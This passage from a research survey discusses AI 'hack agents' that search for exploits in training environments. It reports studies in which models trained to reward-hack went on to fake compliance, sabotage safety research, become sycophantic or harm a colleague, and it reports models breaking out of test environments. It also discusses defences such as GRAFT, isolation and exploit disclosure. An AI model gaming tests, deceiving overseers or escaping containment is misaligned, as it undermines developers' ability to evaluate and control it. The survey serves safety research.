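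The risk depends on what the agent can do. The curious agents at Electronic Arts could only sense a game map and move a character around it, so a policy that learned to escape from the map could not act outside the game. Its discoveries could still spoil the game if players copied them, and Fuchs and colleagues did not say which of their ice hockey strategies were exploits. In a language model, the same network that attacks a verifier can also answer questions, write software and run commands, so training it to hack could change how it does any of these.

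### Does the habit spread?

The main evidence that such an agent can be a risk comes from MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, who in 2025 trained language models on coding tasks with tests that the models could cheat. The models learned about the exploits beforehand, either from the prompt or from documents. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), models that learned to hack went on to fake compliance with their training, sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*, meaning training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to many others.

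When the training prompt described reward hacking as acceptable, the models still learned to hack but did not become more broadly misaligned. This technique is called *inoculation prompting*. Jose and Stastny presume that models learn to associate cheating with general bad conduct from the text they first train on. A model with permission to hack is not breaking a rule, so this association may have less effect. This is encouraging for testers, because hack agents already have instructions to look for exploits.

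The effect varied in strength in later experiments. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute repeated the work with four openly available models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. All four learned to hack when the prompt described the exploits but asked the models not to use them. Misalignment rose clearly in some runs and hardly at all in others. One model that had learned about the exploits from documents harmed a colleague to gain influence in 65 percent of trials of one test, but its average across all the tests was 12.8 percent.

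Golechha and colleagues found no clear benefit from giving models permission to hack during training. Models trained with permission were the most misaligned on two of their tests. However, they made this comparison on one small model, with a single run for each wording of the prompt.

Jose and Stastny found a benefit from giving models permission to hack during training. They trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, so an honest solution would fail. Models that learned to hack without permission became clearly more misaligned, while those trained with permission scored about the same as models that had never learned to hack. Each result comes from five runs.

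They also tried giving the permission in advance. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as a way for developers to find and fix weaknesses in their environments. A developer might well want a hack agent to see its work this way. The model came to endorse this view and defended it in debate. But after it learned to hack, it was more misaligned than models that had not seen the documents, with combined misalignment scores of 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 across the five runs without documents. How a hack agent describes its role is therefore weak evidence of how training has affected it.

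The researchers who trained larger models on deliberately varied hackable tasks, without telling the models about any exploits beforehand, saw a lot of hacking but almost no broader misalignment. One of their explanations is that a model rewarded for the same few exploits develops a general disposition to cheat, while one that needs many different exploits learns only the exploits themselves. If so, the variety that makes a tester useful would also make it safer. But they proposed this explanation after seeing the results.

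The evidence that hacking itself spreads to new tasks is more consistent. Beigi and colleagues found that an agent trained only to game coding tasks also became more sycophantic. After EleutherAI trained GPT-OSS and Qwen on known exploits, GPT-OSS also used unfamiliar ones without being asked, but Qwen rarely did. A testing agent would be much safer to keep if it hacked only when asked.

### Prompting the tester, or discarding it

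The simplest precaution is to prompt a model to hack instead of training it to. The hacker-fixer loops and BenchJack both work this way, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. The model therefore doesn't develop a lasting habit of hacking, though it could still cause harm during the search. Prompting may also miss exploits that a trained tester would find, as it did in Liu and colleagues' test on real regulations.

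Developers who train the tester can use a separate copy of the model and delete it afterwards. Beigi and colleagues start the learner from a version that was never trained as a hack agent, so it has none of the hack agent's learned behavior. But deleting the tester is inconvenient, because every repair or later change to the environment calls for another search, and the records of its attacks remain. A team that keeps the tester for these searches has to protect it from misuse.

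If the habit develops in a model that the developers want to keep, they need a way to remove it. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, try to confine hacking to a removable part of the network. Their method, GRAFT, works as follows:

1. Add two sets of new parameters to an existing model, one to keep and one to remove later.
2. Let the model attempt tasks with both sets switched on, while a monitor flags the hacks it recognises.
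3. After a flagged attempt, update only the removable set. After any other attempt, update both.
4. At intervals, train the model with the removable set switched off, preferably on tasks that it cannot hack, so that it learns to work without that set.
5. When training ends, delete the removable set.

The monitor doesn't affect the reward for the main tasks, so the model has no incentive to hide its hacks. Ward and colleagues tested this on an arithmetic game in which the model returns both a solution and the program that tests it. The model could cheat in three ways, and the monitor recognised only one. When the researchers penalised flagged attempts in ordinary training, the model stopped using that method but cheated in another way in about 26 percent of attempts. With GRAFT, it used the recognised hack in up to 38 percent of attempts during training, but after the deletion it hardly hacked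 at all. On a version of the game that does not allow cheating, it also solved about 16 percentage points more problems than before training.

GRAFT can fail if what the removable parameters learn from recognised hacks does not generalise to unrecognised ones. Deleting those parameters may also remove some useful skill. In some settings, the model hacked on every attempt, so it had no honest successes to learn from. The reinforcement-learning experiments used models of up to 8 billion parameters, with simple monitors and tasks that took a single answer. The main results count hacks, so they don't show whether deleting the parameters would also undo broader misalignment.

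A developer could in principle switch the removable set on for testing and off for everything else. Ward and colleagues found that what the set had learned sometimes carried over to other kinds of hacking in other environments, as a tester would need it to. But anyone with access to the weights could easily turn the hacking back on. Hidden triggers are also a concern, since *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment until a particular context triggers it.

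### Isolating the tester

Isolation limits what a tester can do while it works. Zhong and colleagues gave the hack agent, fixer and solver separate environments, and Zeng and colleagues let the hack agent read the verifier but not edit it. Wang and colleagues ran BenchJack inside a container in their experiments, but they also offer it as a set of instructions for ordinary coding agents. Its isolation then depends on how the user has set up the agent.

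Hack agents are harder to isolate than most programs. A container's rules may also have gaps, and an agent told to look for gaps may try to get out. Isolation has already failed with capable models. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments before the models breached another company's systems.

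Strict isolation can also hide exploits. Downloading published solutions was a recurring exploit in Xiaomi's coding tasks, and an agent without network access cannot do it. Developers can put copies of websites inside the container, but the tester can then find leaks only on the sites they copied. To find out what a learner could do with a live network, developers must give a tester similar access or examine the network rules another way.

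### When to publish an exploit

Security researchers usually report a flaw privately and publish the details after the software's maker has repaired it. *P2Patch* (2026), which studies automatic repairs, follows this practice when a released repair turns out to be incomplete. It describes the type of weakness but withholds the working attack until a new repair is available, which makes the results harder for others to reproduce. *MobileCybench* (2026), which tests agents that attack mobile apps, found 23 previously unreported flaws but describes only those that were already public. It also withholds the agents' exploits and run logs.

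Zhong and colleagues were more open and released the hackable tasks, the recorded exploits, the repaired verifiers and the software that runs the loop, even though some of the repairs were incomplete. Their openness is defensible because an exploit in a benchmark doesn't expose anyone's private data, and people who rely on the benchmark need to know that its scores may be wrong. Other researchers can also use the records to develop defences.

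Ward and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on attempts from this collection, half of them hacks, and then told it to hack 99 new tasks. When trained with GRAFT, which confines the hacks to one set of parameters, the model hacked none of them. A control model trained on the same records without GRAFT hacked about 80 percent of the tasks, compared with roughly 30 percent for the original model. Published exploits can therefore help train a model to hack, but they can also help suppress hacking. Each figure comes from a single training run.

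Even written discussion of exploits may affect later models. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, preliminary work at Anthropic by Hu, Wright and colleagues, found that training on documents that discussed a model's tendency to hack, without demonstrating hacking, could raise or lower that tendency. A public list of exploits could have a similar effect if it ended up in training data.

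Waiting for repairs does not solve every problem. In *After Cheap Discovery*, Sistany (2026) argues that the flaws an organisation leaves unrepaired are disproportionately the expensive ones built into a product's design, and that the list of them is valuable in itself. Training environments have such flaws too. For example, no patch to the verifier could repair the file-deletion task. Developers can retire such a task, but copies may survive in other collections. Developers also need to keep their own exploit lists where the learner cannot read them.

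Delay protects even less when the tester itself is public. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) points out that the maker of a tool for attacking one program can withhold it until that program is safe. A general-purpose agent has no single target, so its maker has no single repair to wait for. The same is true of BenchJack, since anyone can run it on benchmarks that the tool's developers never examined.

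### The dispute over open-ended search

Novelty search and quality-diversity search are often used in *open-ended search*, which aims to keep producing new things instead of reaching a fixed goal. Supporters value its ability to surprise people. This unpredictability clearly helps testers, because a search that did only what its designer expected would miss flaws like box surfing in hide-and-seek. Critics object that it also makes the search hard to control.

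Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, argue that the difficulty arises because designers influence such a search indirectly. Their argument can be applied to an agent that tests for bugs. The designer wants to find and repair flaws, but the program rewards something else that should lead to them, such as reaching unfamiliar positions or scoring unearned points. The agent then develops habits that earned this reward in training, but in a new setting those habits may neither earn the reward nor help the designer find and repair flaws. At each step, the agent's behaviour can move further from what the designer wanted.

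They also pose the problem of *selective discovery*, which means finding the desirable results of a search without ever trying the catastrophic ones. In one proposed test, a MAP-Elites search must fill certain cells of its grid with good solutions while never finding a high-scoring solution for certain forbidden cells. A tester with access to real accounts or machines needs this ability because a single attempt could do damage, but a game tester hardly does, since a crash in a simulation is harmless and often what it is looking for.

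Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, argue that unpredictability is part of what makes a system open-ended. By the definition they use, an observer who stops learning today will always find some of the system's later products harder to predict than earlier ones. Passing a safety check now may therefore be little evidence of how the system will behave later. They accept that open-ended methods can make other systems more robust, but say the risks of the search itself still need to be studied.

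One suggested safeguard is to keep exploration close to behaviour known to be safe. This would make an exploit-hunting agent less effective, because many exploits are far from normal behaviour. The penalty that keeps Beigi and colleagues' hack agent close to normal language has the same drawback.

Most game-testing agents do not meet the definition. A curious agent on a fixed map uses up its novelty bonuses, and successful strategies became rarer in the later rounds of the ice hockey search. Sheth and colleagues also accept weaker safety guarantees for games, where little is at stake. Their objection applies more strongly to a language-model tester that uses tools, keeps notes between sessions and runs for a long time.

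Some supporters of open-ended search also consider it risky. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) calls this search an aggressive form of exploration and warns that the risk grows when a system acts directly in its environment. It suggests that existing methods for safe exploration in reinforcement learning may help. Sheth and colleagues doubt that existing safety methods will be enough on their own.

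Developers could test how predictable a hack agent's search is with an experiment that Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman proposed for open-ended search in general. They would run a search for a fixed time, copy it, and let the copies continue separately with different random choices. If all the copies kept attacking the verifier they had been given, the developers would have some reason to expect the same of the next run. If a few began to probe the container instead, a single run that attacked only the verifier would be poor evidence that the agent was under control.
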